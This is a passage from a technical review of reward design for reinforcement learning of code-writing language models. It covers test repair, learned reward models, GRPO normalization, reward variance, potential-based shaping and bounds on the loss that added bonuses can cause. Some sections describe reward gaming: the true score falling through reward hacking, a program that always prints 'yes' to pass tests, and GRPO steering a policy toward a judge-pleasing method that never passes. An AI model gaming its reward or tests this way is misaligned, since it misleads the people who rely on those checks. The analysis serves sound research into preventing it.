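Developers who know that their tests are faulty can also fix them. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping*, began with contest problems that already had about 100 tests each. A language model wrote programs that passed some of these tests but not all, then wrote new tests designed to make such programs fail. The team checked that each new input met the problem's constraints, computed the expected output with a reference solution, and kept the test only if it caught at least one faulty program. They then grouped the tests by which programs they caught and selected tests from every group, so that the suite covered many kinds of bug.

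They used these tests to train Qwen3-32B and measured its score on LiveCodeBench.

| Training reward | LiveCodeBench score |
|---|---|
| Original tests | 65.41 |
| Tests that a language model wrote directly | 65.75 |
| New tests | 67.84 |
| New tests, with a small partial credit | 68.39 |

The improved tests alone added 2.4 points, about the margin by which a reward model typically wins. The tests that a language model wrote without seeing faulty programs made almost no difference.

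Another option is to improve how the check compares outputs. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Training Bottlenecks*, replaced exact matching with a comparison that tolerates small rounding differences and treats lists and tuples with the same contents as equal. The policy learned faster and reached higher test accuracy. They also report about 25% better evaluation accuracy, but they infer this partly from the new comparison accepting more programs, and a lenient check may also accept more wrong ones.

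Repairing tests for whole software projects is harder. Rajan found that 61.9% of the repair tests that a language model wrote failed on the real fix, so using them would have replaced false positives with false negatives. Checking each new test against the real fix first filters out the faulty ones. With that check, Rajan produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong patches in SWE-smith's data.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues mostly left the tests unchanged and added the missing requirements to the task descriptions. In one case, adding a single sentence raised the starting model's successes from zero to seven out of eight attempts. But only 184 of 588 attempted repairs met their standards, and they removed the tasks they could not repair.

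Repairs by engineers take a lot of time and can still leave errors. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) describes an automated audit that flagged 387 of the benchmark's 731 tasks for revision. According to Rajan, the maintainers spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 tasks in all. Rajan then attacked 100 of the tasks in the new version, and 23 of them still accepted a wrong patch.

### Does error correction explain CodeScaler's results?

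Averaged over the two policies, CodeScaler beat the tests by 2.9 points on DeepCoder, which has the best tests, and by 1.7 on KodCode and 1.4 on rStarCoder, whose tests are synthetic. This is the opposite of what we would expect if it beat the tests mainly by correcting their errors, since its lead should then be largest where the tests are worst.

This comparison is flawed, however, because CodeScaler had trained on programs written for the DeepCoder problems. It may have scored new programs for those problems more accurately than programs for unfamiliar ones, which could have raised its lead on DeepCoder enough to hide the effect of test quality. The pattern is also weak, because with the 8B policy the lead was slightly larger on KodCode than on DeepCoder.

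Familiarity with the problems doesn't affect the experiment that compared reward models trained on DeepCoder's and KodCode's test results, because neither model had trained on the rStarCoder problems used for the comparison. Training with the KodCode reward model produced a worse policy, as one would expect if reward models inherit the mistakes that synthetic tests share. KodCode's programs may also have been less useful as training examples for other reasons, such as the difficulty of the problems.

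There is no direct evidence that CodeScaler is more accurate than DeepCoder's tests, because Zhu, Zhou and colleagues measured its accuracy against those tests. Given one program that passed and one that failed, CodeScaler scored the passing program higher 87.9% of the time. Every disagreement counts as CodeScaler's mistake, even if the tests were wrong. In the disagreement they print in full, CodeScaler was clearly wrong. The problem was to move black balls to the right of a row and white balls to the left, and CodeScaler gave a correct program 3.9 and a program that solved the reverse problem 7.5. Settling the question would require checking a sample of the disagreements by hand or with stronger tests.

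Correcting errors with better tests made little difference in Zhang's short runs on MBPP, but Zhang, Yan and colleagues gained 2.4 points from it on harder contest problems, even though their original test suites were already large. Error correction could therefore explain some of CodeScaler's lead. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues instead attribute the lead to the graded score, which they say gives the policy more to learn from than a pass or fail.

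## How do sparse rewards and low reward variance slow learning?

When every rollout for a problem gets the same verdict, the tests give GRPO no learning signal, but a reward model such as CodeScaler can still rank the rollouts with its graded scores. However, GRPO turns even tiny score differences into full-sized updates, so the ranking helps only if it reflects real progress.

### Groups with identical rewards

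If a policy solves a problem with probability p, all eight rollouts in a group fail with probability (1 − p)⁸, which is 66% when p is 5% and 92% when p is 1%. Very easy problems are just as uninformative, since all eight rollouts pass 66% of the time when p is 95%. When p is 50%, fewer than one group in 100 has identical rewards.

When every rollout in a group receives the same reward, the formula for the advantage divides zero by zero. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) explains that training code sets the advantages to zero instead. These rollouts still take as long to generate and test as any others. The update is not always zero, however, because many training runs also penalize the model for drifting from the reference model. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) examined 190 mathematics problems that a 1.5B Qwen model had solved either every time or never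 in 512 attempts, and found that this penalty dominated the update on them.

### Small differences become full-sized updates

A reward model rarely gives two rollouts exactly the same score. Suppose it scores four failed rollouts 3.70, 3.71, 3.72 and 3.73. Subtracting the mean (3.715) and dividing by the standard deviation (about 0.011) gives advantages of about −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. Scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 would produce the same advantages.

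The update is the same size whether the program that scored 3.73 is really the closest to working or scored highest only because of a quirk of the network.

Hybrid rewards do not prevent this. HERO limits how much the reward model can change a rejected answer's reward, but dividing by the standard deviation cancels that limit when the checker rejects every answer. For a problem with a 5% success rate, the reward model alone would therefore determine the direction of the update in 66% of groups.

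Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, describe the problem by treating each score as the sum of the output's true quality and some noise. The share of the variation in a group's advantages that comes from noise is then:

noise share = τ² / (V + τ²)

Here V is the variance of true quality within the group and τ² is the variance of the noise. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. If true quality has a standard deviation of 1, noise accounts for about 1% of the total variance. If the rollouts are nearly equal in quality, with a standard deviation of 0.05, noise accounts for 80%.

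They tested this by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct against a reward model on 10,000 chat prompts, with and without the division. Removing the division raised the policy's win rate from 48.7% to 52.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general instructions, and from 61.1% to 68.1% on a set of creative-writing prompts. Removing it had little effect with pass/fail rewards in mathematics.

Removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards can also hurt training. *GDPO* (2026) trained a 1.5B Qwen model to call software tools, with one reward for correctness and another for format. Over five runs, standard GRPO produced the correct format 76% of the time on average, while GRPO without the division never did. Ge (2026) found in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* that the division helped a 1.5B model on mathematics problems but made no clear difference at 7B.

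### Reward variance and noisy gradients

Reward variance measures how widely rewards are spread over the outputs that a policy is likely to produce for one prompt. High reward variance is useful because it means the reward separates those outputs. The variance of gradient estimates, by contrast, measures how much the computed update would change if the policy sampled other rollouts for the same prompt, and engineers try to keep it small.

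With GRPO, low reward variance can make gradient estimates noisier. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that when training divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, the minimum squared error of the estimated gradient is inversely proportional to the reward variance. Halving the reward variance doubles this minimum if nothing else changes, and sampling twice as many rollouts halves it.

### Why an accurate reward can lead to slow learning

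People usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of output pairs it ranks correctly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that accuracy is not enough, because it ignores how far apart the scores are.

Their first theorem concerns the time a policy needs to raise its expected reward by a fixed amount. If V is the reward variance at the start of training, averaged over the prompts, that time is at least proportional to

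V^(−1/3)

A reward variance 1,000 times smaller makes the minimum time to reach a given improvement 10 times longer. This bound holds for any measure of improvement, including true quality and the reward used in training.

The proof starts from an earlier result that the gradient shrinks as the reward variance falls. Razin and colleagues show that the higher derivatives shrink too, so the gradient cannot grow quickly once training begins, and the policy stays in a flat region for some time. The theorem assumes exact gradients and extremely small steps. It also gives only a minimum learning time, so high reward variance does not guarantee fast learning.

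A second theorem uses a simplified policy that can adjust the probability of each complete output separately. For any starting policy of this kind, a perfectly accurate reward can make learning arbitrarily slow if it ranks all outputs correctly but gives them nearly the same score. An almost completely inaccurate reward can make learning fast if it scores one good output far above the rest, even though it misorders the others.

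In a smaller, invented example of this effect, a policy writes each of four programs a quarter of the time, and program 1 is the best.

| Program, best to worst | Accurate reward | Reward minus mean | Inaccurate reward | Reward minus mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | +0.015 | 1.0 | +0.675 |
| 2 | 0.02 | +0.005 | 0.0 | −0.325 |
| 3 | 0.01 | −0.005 | 0.1 | −0.225 |
| 4 | 0.00 | −0.015 | 0.2 | −0.125 |

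The accurate reward orders all six pairs of programs correctly, and the inaccurate one orders only three. In the simplest form of training, the push on each program is proportional to its reward minus the mean reward. The inaccurate reward therefore pushes program 1 upward 45 times as hard as the accurate one does.

The size of the gaps between scores doesn't affect best-of-N selection, and a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for it. This is another reason best-of-N results can be a poor guide to training. Reward variance also depends on the policy, so a reward model that separates one policy's outputs well may give another policy's outputs nearly equal scores.

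### A proxy that beat the "ground truth" at first

Razin and colleagues tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, using general chat prompts from UltraFeedback. Their "ground truth" was ArmoRM, an existing reward model that stood in for human preferences. They trained five proxy reward models on its rankings and varied how many of the training pairs came from the policy's own outputs. They also made a flattened copy of the ground truth that kept its rankings but multiplied its scores for half of the prompts by 0.001.

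| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy, 100% of pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Proxy, 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% |
| Proxy, 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% |
| Proxy, 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% |
| Proxy, 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| Ground truth | 0.256 | 100% |
| Flattened ground truth | 0.111 | 100% |

The researchers trained the policy three times with each reward. In the first couple of epochs, the proxy with a variance of 0.630 raised the ground-truth score faster than training on the ground truth itself, even though it misranked about a third of the pairs. With longer training, its gains levelled off sooner, and they warn that the true score can eventually fall through reward hacking. Training on the flattened reward was much slower than training on the less accurate proxies. Training on SWE-RM's score alone also started fast but finished weaker than training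 on tests.

After one epoch, the correlation between reward variance and the gain in ground-truth score was 0.83. It was much weaker in three repeats with a 1B model: 0.41 with the same setup, 0.26 with different initial fine-tuning, and 0.39 with another reward model as the ground truth. In all four experiments, an average of reward variance and accuracy predicted the gain better than variance alone.

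Because the ground truth was itself a reward model, the experiment compares learned rewards with one another and does not show that a proxy can beat tests. Pass/fail rewards also have an unusual property. Among all rewards between 0 and 1 with the same average, a reward that takes only the values 0 and 1 has the highest variance:

variance = p(1 − p)

The variance of a pass/fail reward scored 0 or 1 is 0.25 at a pass rate of 50%, the maximum for any reward between 0 and 1. It falls to 0.0475 at a pass rate of 5% and 0.0099 at 1%. A learned score on the same scale can therefore have much higher variance than the test reward only on problems that the policy nearly always fails or nearly always passes.

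### What changes under GRPO

The main Pythia runs used RLOO, a training method that subtracts the average reward of the other outputs for the same prompt but does not divide by the standard deviation. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which removes much of the effect the theory describes. In the four-program example, GRPO gives program 1 an advantage of +1.34 with the accurate reward and +1.70 with the inaccurate one, so a 45-fold difference shrinks to 27%. GRPO would also undo nearly all of the flattening, because multiplying every score for a prompt by 0.001 barely changes the advantages.

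The same problem applies to the proxy's head start, much of which should disappear under GRPO. The team scaled every reward to have a variance of 1 across all prompts and outputs, so the proxy's reward variance of 0.630 means that about 63% of its variation was between outputs for the same prompt. The figure for the ground truth was about 26%. The rest of the variation was between prompts, and training ignores it once it subtracts each prompt's mean reward. GRPO would then rescale the remaining differences to the same size for both rewards.

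Low variance still matters for pass/fail rewards, because rescaling cannot make more rollouts pass. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that the size of GRPO's update with these rewards is proportional to the group's standard deviation, or to the variance if GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation. If the pass rate falls from 50% to 5% and passing and failing rollouts differ as much as before, the update shrinks by a factor of 2.3 with the division and 5.3 without it.

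Razin and colleagues ran GRPO with four public reward models, but sampled only two outputs per prompt. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that dividing by the standard deviation then preserves only which output scored higher. With a 1B Pythia policy, the reward model with the lowest variance (0.405) gave the largest gain in ground-truth score, 0.131, while the one with the highest variance (0.549) gave a gain of 0.080. The high-variance model was also the least accurate of the four, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of variance. With two Llama policies, the four reward models gave similar gains.

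### Grading the wrong answers

HERO offers more direct evidence, because it uses GRPO and adds graded scores to a real answer checker. In one test, Tao and colleagues had the reward model grade only the answers the checker rejected, while every accepted answer earned the same reward. Grading the rejected answers raised the average score on easily checked tests from 59.4 to 61.4, and the score on hard-to-check problems from 62.2 to 68.4.

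The larger gain on hard-to-check problems fits the idea that ranking failed rollouts helps when the checker gives no signal. But grading rejected answers also reduces the harm from false negatives, so the gain could come from either effect.

Other experiments show that giving a group unequal rewards is not enough by itself to improve performance. When Wu and colleagues added random rewards to the test results of software-repair agents, the agents did no better than with tests alone. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) examined groups in which every rollout passes. Adding artificial rollouts with a reward of zero gives the passing ones a positive advantage. In a group with eight passes, each pass gets an advantage of about +0.33 with one artificial failure and +0.97 with eight, but the larger advantages did not lead to better performance.

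### Partial credit for passing some tests

Developers can also get graded rewards from the tests themselves. Zhang, Yan and colleagues, who raised Qwen3-32B's scores with improved contest tests, gave a program a reward of 1.1 for passing every test, −0.1 for passing none, and otherwise a tenth of the fraction of tests it passed. A program that passed half the tests earned only 0.05.

They compared this reward with an all-or-nothing reward on three sets of tests, using GRPO with eight rollouts per problem. In each pair of results, the all-or-nothing reward comes first.

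| Tests used in training | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces |
|---|---|---|
| Original tests | 65.41 / 66.30 | 35.56 / 37.74 |
| New tests | 67.84 / 68.39 | 38.47 / 38.50 |
| New tests, without removing invalid inputs | 66.02 / 67.21 | 35.91 / 38.15 |

Partial credit scored higher in all six comparisons, though in one by only 0.03 points. The gains were largest with the unfiltered tests, where an invalid test can make a correct program fail. This suggests that partial credit helped at least in part by reducing the effect of false negatives.

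The experiment was not a demanding test of sparse rewards, because the team kept only problems that the starting model solved in two to nine of ten attempts. Even at a 20% success rate, all eight rollouts fail only 17% of the time. Varying the partial credit between 0.05 and 0.20 made little difference, perhaps because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, which largely cancels the credit's size in groups without a full pass.

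Partial credit has the same weakness as a reward model's score, because GRPO magnifies small differences whether or not they reflect progress. For example, a program that always prints "yes" passes half of a problem's tests if half of them expect that answer. Wang and colleagues found that partial credit can also backfire.

### Finding groups with both passes and failures

Another remedy is to keep the pass/fail reward but change which problems the policy trains on. DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, samples rollouts for more problems than it needs and discards any problem whose rollouts all pass or all fail. According to *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026), this step contributed more than any other to DAPO's accuracy gain over GRPO.

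Replacing groups whose rewards are all the same can require many extra rollouts. With eight rollouts per group, a problem with a 5% success rate needs about 24 rollouts on average to produce one usable group, and a problem with a 1% success rate needs about 104. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains a model to write database queries, draws 12 times as many problems as it needs and samples 16 answers for each. It therefore generates 192 answers for every group in the update, although the unused answers skip the more compute-intensive training step.

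DAPO also discards most groups from the hardest problems, so the policy trains mainly on problems of medium difficulty. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) addresses this by sampling more rollouts for hard problems. The table shows how the chance that every rollout fails changes with group size.

| Success rate | 8 rollouts | 16 rollouts | 64 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17% | 3% | almost 0% |
| 5% | 66% | 44% | 4% |
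| 1% | 92% | 85% | 53% |

Doubling the group from 8 to 16 helps a lot at a success rate of 5% but hardly at all at 1%. Other methods try to avoid wasting rollouts. *Improving Sampling Efficiency in RLVR through Adaptive Rollout and Response Reuse* (2025) samples in stages and stops once a correct answer appears. If every rollout fails and an earlier correct answer to the same problem exists, it replaces one of the rollouts with that answer. *ThinkPrior* (2026) predicts each problem's difficulty before sampling rollouts and can supply better candidates for DAPO's filter.

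### Starting from a partly written solution

A curriculum makes a hard problem easier at first and restores the difficulty as the policy improves. *StepCoder* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gave the policy the beginning of a correct solution and had it write the rest. When the policy succeeded often enough, more of the solution was removed, until the policy had to write the whole program.

They reason that a program is correct only if the policy gets every conditional statement right, so the chance of success falls quickly as programs get longer. If the policy must write three conditional statements and gets each right 30% of the time, it succeeds in 2.7% of attempts, and all eight rollouts fail 80% of the time. If it has to write only the last one, it succeeds in 30% of attempts, and all eight rollouts fail only 6% of the time.

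A 6.7B DeepSeek model trained with the full method solved 36.1% of the problems in a cleaned-up programming benchmark, compared with 34.6% when trained without the curriculum. The curriculum added 1.0 point on introductory problems, 1.8 on interview problems and 1.5 on competition problems, where the score rose from 7.1% to 8.6%. These runs used PPO, which does not discard groups with identical rewards, so the effect under GRPO might differ. The method requires a correct solution to every training problem.

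### Learned judges compared with these remedies

Two of the earlier experiments partly tested learned judges against simpler remedies, namely sampling more rollouts and filtering tasks by difficulty. Cao and He's critic beat tests alone with half as many rollouts per problem. Shum and colleagues' hybrid also beat tests alone, even though the team had left out tasks that were too easy or too hard, which should have reduced how many groups had identical rewards. Both results suggest that a learned score does more than break ties.

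On DeepCoder's problems, CodeScaler's lead over the tests was larger with the 14B policy than with the 8B one. The stronger policy should have had fewer groups in which every program failed and more in which every program passed, so this result also fits poorly with the idea that CodeScaler's advantage comes mainly from ranking failures. Ranking correct programs might account for some of the difference.

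HERO still has not been compared with resampling. Tao and colleagues do not list DAPO's filter among their training settings, so a checker-only run that discarded uninformative groups might have scored closer to HERO.

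## When does an added reward change what the model learns to do?

An added reward leaves the goal unchanged if it adds the same total to every rollout of a given prompt. A judge's score for the finished output cannot meet that condition, because it is meant to reward some rollouts more than others. It can therefore favour a policy that solves fewer problems. Capping the score limits this loss, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which removes the protection on the hardest problems.

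### Rewarding progress without changing the goal

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a lecture on reward shaping, cites a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles around the starting point, because it earned reward on the part of each lap that headed towards the goal and lost none on the way back.

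Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to avoid this. Their method gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which can stand for how promising the state is. Moving from state s to state s′ then earns an extra reward of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that reduces the value of later rewards. With γ = 1, driving away costs exactly what driving towards the goal earned, so a full circle earns nothing.

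When a language model writes a program, the state is the prompt plus the text generated so far. The potential could be a learned estimate of the chance that the finished program will pass its tests. The table shows two invented programs, with γ = 1. Program A passes its tests and earns a reward of 1 at the end, and program B fails and earns 0.

| Stage | Potential of A | Reward for A | Potential of B | Reward for B |
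|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 0.4 | | 0.4 | |
| After line 1 | 0.6 | +0.2 | 0.6 | +0.2 |
| After line 2 | 0.9 | +0.3 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| Finished | 0 | +0.1 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Total | | +0.6 | | −0.4 |

The mistake in B's second line costs it 0.4 at once, before any test has run. Yet the totals still differ by exactly 1, as they would without shaping. Adding up the extra rewards over N steps shows why:

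[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s_N) − Φ(s_N₋₁)] = Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

When the shaping terms are summed over a rollout, all the potentials cancel except the first, Φ(s₀), and the last, Φ(s_N). The policy cannot influence Φ(s₀), which depends only on the prompt. If Φ(s_N) is zero, shaping therefore lowers the total reward of every rollout for that prompt by the same amount. This preserves the order of all policies, not just which one is best, as *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out. The full order matters for language models because they rarely reach the best possible policy.

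*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows that a nonzero final potential can change which policy an agent learns. Suppose an agent can end in a state that earns 100 and has a potential of 10, or in one that earns nothing and has a potential of 1,000. With γ = 1, the first ending is worth 110 and the second 1,000, so the agent learns to choose the one that earns nothing. Setting the last shaping reward to zero does not solve the problem, because the potential of the second-to-last state can mislead the agent in the same way. The final potential must also be zero when a rollout stops at a time limit. A learned potential will not automatically end at zero, so developers have to set the final value to zero themselves.

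Ng and colleagues also proved that no other kind of added reward is safe in every environment. Bahrpeyma (2026) stresses in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that this does not make every other bonus harmful. Some are safe under extra assumptions, such as bonuses that later deductions fully cancel by the end of the episode. A potential can also change during training, provided each transition subtracts the old state's potential as it was when the agent left and adds the new state's potential as it is when the agent arrives.

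### Why a potential cannot rank failures

Because of the same cancellation, every failed rollout has the same total reward if only success earns a reward and the final potential is zero, as *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) notes. A potential therefore cannot give one failed program a higher total reward than another, whereas HERO and SWE-RM can do so even when every rollout fails.

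A potential has no effect in ordinary GRPO. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) explains that GRPO usually gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, computed from the rollout's reward. Shaping shifts all the rewards in a group by the same constant, and subtracting the group mean removes that shift. A potential can help only if the training method gives different steps different credit, as PPO and some variants of GRPO do.

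Even then, the theory guarantees that the added reward is safe, not that it speeds up learning. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found that these rewards made learning only marginally faster on a humanoid robot, though they were less sensitive to changes in scale than ordinary shaping rewards. Bahrpeyma also cites experiments in which adding a constant to the potential improved learning in neural networks, although in theory it should make no difference.

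### Baselines and critics

A learned model can also predict the reward, and training can subtract this prediction, called a baseline, from the actual reward. The network that makes the prediction is usually called a critic. Subtracting the baseline makes updates less noisy without changing their average.

Suppose a policy writes program A or program B with equal probability, and a reward model scores them 11 and 10. In the simplest form of training, with a single adjustable weight that favours A, sampling A changes the weight by 11 × 0.5 = +5.5 and sampling B changes it by 10 × (−0.5) = −5. The average change is +0.25, but individual updates vary widely. After subtracting a baseline of 10.5, A's reward is +0.5 and B's is −0.5, so either sample changes the weight by +0.25.

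In general, if π(y) is the probability of output y and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the policy's weights, a baseline b contributes on average

Σ π(y) b ∇log π(y) = b ∇Σ π(y) = b ∇1 = 0

because the probabilities always add up to 1. The step that moves b outside the sum requires b to be the same for every output. A critic may look at the prompt, or at the tokens already written when it judges the next one, but not at the choice it is helping to evaluate.

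Gorinski, Zimmer and colleagues (2023) broke this rule in *Automatic Unit Test Data Generation and Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning for Code Synthesis*. Their critic reads the finished program and predicts its test-based reward, and they subtract that prediction from the actual reward. They acknowledge that this introduces bias. If the critic predicted every reward perfectly, the difference would always be zero and the model would have nothing to learn from.

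They hoped the critic would notice differences that the tests miss. Their example is a pair of Fibonacci functions that both pass, although only one handles negative inputs without crashing. But if the critic scored the more robust function higher, subtracting that score would give that function the smaller advantage. Cao and He avoid this by adding their critic's score instead.

Shaping with a potential works like subtracting a critic's prediction, because after any step, the shaped reward still to come equals the final reward minus the current potential. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for learners that store a separate value for each state and action, shaping produces the same updates as using the potential as the initial value estimates. Klassen adds that the ideal potential for each state is the expected reward from that state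 under the best policy.

### A score at the end changes the goal

SWE-RM's score has a different effect because it stays in the total. It works like a potential that nobody sets to zero at the end. Leaving aside the penalty for unfinished rollouts, the hybrid reward is the test result (1 or 0) plus the score, so for any policy

average reward = pass rate + average score

Consider two invented policies:

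| Policy | Issues solved | Average score | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| B | 40% | 0.9 | 1.3 |

Policy B receives more than twice as much reward while solving fewer issues. Every solved issue still receives more reward than every unsolved one, but the higher score on all of B's repairs outweighs its lower pass rate.

If a policy could produce a passing repair every time, the conflict would disappear, since a pass always earns more than a failure. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse et al., 2022) covers such cases in general, working out which reward changes preserve the best policies in a particular task. In practice, a policy often has to choose between methods without knowing whether either will work. It might prefer a repair with a 40% chance of passing to one with a 50% chance because the judge scores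 the first one higher.

The example also requires a badly calibrated judge. If a policy solves 50% of issues, a calibrated judge's scores for its repairs average 0.5, so the average reward is twice the pass rate. If the calibration error is at most e for every policy being compared, each policy's average score is within e of its pass rate. The policy with the highest average reward then has a pass rate at most e below the best policy's.

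Shum and colleagues measured a calibration error of 0.047 to 0.080 for SWE-RM on rollouts from three models. If these figures held for every policy that training could reach, the loss would be at most 8 percentage points. But training favours rollouts that SWE-RM scores too highly, so the error may grow as the policy changes.

PPOCoder, an earlier method that Shojaee, Jain and colleagues introduced in *Execution-based Code Generation using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), had a weaker safeguard. They considered test results too sparse, so they added two scores for how closely a program's structure and data flow match a reference solution. The reward is the sum of these scores and a test result, which is 1 for passing every test and −0.3 for failing any. A correct program that uses an unusual method and scores 0.2 on each match earns 1.4, less than the 1.5 earned by a near copy of the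 reference that scores 0.9 on each but has one mistake that makes it fail.

*Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization* (2025) also rewards resemblance, but only for rollouts with a wrong final answer, which get partial credit for how similar their code is to code from successful rollouts. This method needs no extra judge, but it can't rank the failed rollouts unless at least one rollout has succeeded.

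CodeScaler and DeepSeek's reward model replaced the test results during reinforcement learning instead of adding to them. This leaves no test-based objective for the shaping theorem to preserve, and the policy's goal becomes whatever the reward model scores highly. Bahrpeyma separates replacement from shaping for this reason.

### How much can a limited bonus cost?

Developers can limit the possible loss by limiting the score. Suppose the judge moves each reward up or down by at most a. Let p* be the highest pass rate any available policy can reach, and b* that policy's average bonus. Let p and b be the pass rate and average bonus of the policy that earns the most total reward. Since that policy earns at least as much as the one with the highest pass rate,

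p + b ≥ p* + b*

and therefore

p* − p ≤ b − b* ≤ 2a

The last step holds because both average bonuses lie between −a and a. The best policy under the combined reward therefore gives up at most 2a in pass rate. The loss cannot exceed the difference between the two average bonuses, so it reaches 2a only if the judge always gives its lowest score to the policy with the higher pass rate and its highest score to the other.

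| Added reward | Range | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1's format bonus | 0 to 0.1 | 10 points |
| HERO with α = 0.1 | −0.1 to 0.1 | 20 points |
| Wu and colleagues' comparison of failures | −0.15 to 0.15 | 30 points |
| SWE-RM's score | 0 to 1 | 100 points |

The first row comes from Roitman, who reports that DeepSeek gave the format score a weight of 0.1, small enough not to dominate the reward for correct answers. SWE-RM's range is so wide that the bound guarantees nothing, so any assurance has to come from SWE-RM's calibration.

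### What group normalization does to the bound

The bound applies to the policy that maximizes average reward, but GRPO does not maximize average reward when it divides by each group's standard deviation. On hard problems, the policy can learn the opposite of what it would learn by maximizing average reward.

Suppose a policy can use two methods on a problem. The first passes 2% of the time, but the judge subtracts 0.005 for its appearance. The second never passes, but the judge adds 0.005 because it looks good. The first method earns 0.015 on average and the second earns 0.005. With a = 0.005, the bound allows the best policy to lose at most 1 percentage point of pass rate, so it cannot abandon the first method, because that would lose 2 points.

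Now suppose GRPO samples four rollouts of each method. In 92% of groups, all eight rollouts fail. The mean reward in those groups is zero and the standard deviation is 0.005, so the first method gets an advantage of −1 and the second gets +1. When one rollout passes, the first method's advantages average only 0.73 higher than the second's. That lead in about 8% of groups is too small to offset a deficit of 2 in the other 92%, so GRPO trains the policy to use the method that never passes.

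Making the bonus smaller would hardly help, because GRPO would scale it back up when it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Without that division, the average update would favour the first method, as the bound implies. Cao and He's formula also avoids the problem, because it does not use the critic when every rollout fails.

DeepSeek-R1's format bonus is less risky than a judge's score, even when GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. A policy can learn the format quickly, and once every rollout follows it, the bonus no longer distinguishes between them. A judge's scores almost always differ between rollouts, so they can keep affecting what the policy learns.

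### Scoring programs line by line

Several projects have tried to give credit within a rollout, where a potential could help. CodeRL (Le et al., 2022) trained a critic to predict whether a program would pass its tests and used it to score every token. Gorinski et al. tried similar scores for individual steps and found that they often made training worse. They suspect this happened because their critics had learned from complete programs but then had to judge unfinished ones.

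Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Process-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, trained a reward model to judge individual lines of code. They started with correct programs and had a larger model change one line at a time, either altering what the line did or rewriting it to do the same thing. They ran the tests and labeled the changed line good if the program passed and bad if it failed. The reward model correctly classified 84% of good lines but only 65% of bad ones.

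This labelling method can penalize a line that begins a different but workable solution, because the remaining lines of the original program may not fit it and the tests will then fail. According to Ye and colleagues, Dai and colleagues (2024) had a language model complete each partial program before testing it. The resulting labels are closer to a good potential because they measure whether the code so far can still lead to a working program. Bruches, Grebenkin and colleagues (2026), in *RM-RF*, compare the feedback from Dai and colleagues' reward model to that of a person debugging unfinished code.

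Ye and colleagues add up the scores for all the lines instead of rewarding the change in score from one line to the next. If every good line scores 0.8, a correct five-line program gets 4 and a correct ten-line program gets 8, before any discounting. As in the bicycle example, this creates an unintended incentive, because the policy can get more reward by writing a longer program. Rewarding the changes in score and setting the final potential to zero would remove that incentive, but the reward would then also have to include the test result, which their reinforcement learning stage leaves out.

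The 770-million-parameter CodeT5+ model was trained and then tested on 100 MBPP problems with extra tests. Pass@k is the share of problems that at least one of k sampled programs solves.

| Training reward | Pass@1 | Pass@10 | Pass@80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 18.0 | 41.6 | 60.3 |
| Whole-program reward model, trained on the line data | 20.1 | 39.7 | 57.9 |
| Whole-program reward model, trained on rankings | 18.2 | 41.9 | 62.0 |
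| CodeRL | 18.1 | 42.0 | 61.0 |
| PPOCoder | 18.5 | 42.4 | 61.9 |
| Line-by-line scores | 18.7 | 43.0 | 63.8 |

Line-by-line scoring did best when the policy had many attempts, but a whole-program reward model did best when it had only one. Line-by-line scoring beat PPOCoder by 1.9 points at 80 attempts, or about two problems, and by 0.2 points at one attempt. Its lead at 80 attempts was larger on problems with long solutions, where it scored 59.6 to PPOCoder's 53.4. This fits the idea that credit for individual lines matters more in longer programs, but the evidence comes from an even smaller set of problems and a very small model.

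Rewards for progress come closer to true potentials. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur et al., 2024) scores each step of a mathematical solution by how much it changes the chance that a separate policy will reach the right answer from there. If the last estimate matches the result, these changes add up to the result minus the starting chance, so the total still depends only on correctness. The paper reports accuracy gains of more than 6% over training with an outcome reward model, and five to six times better sample efficiency.

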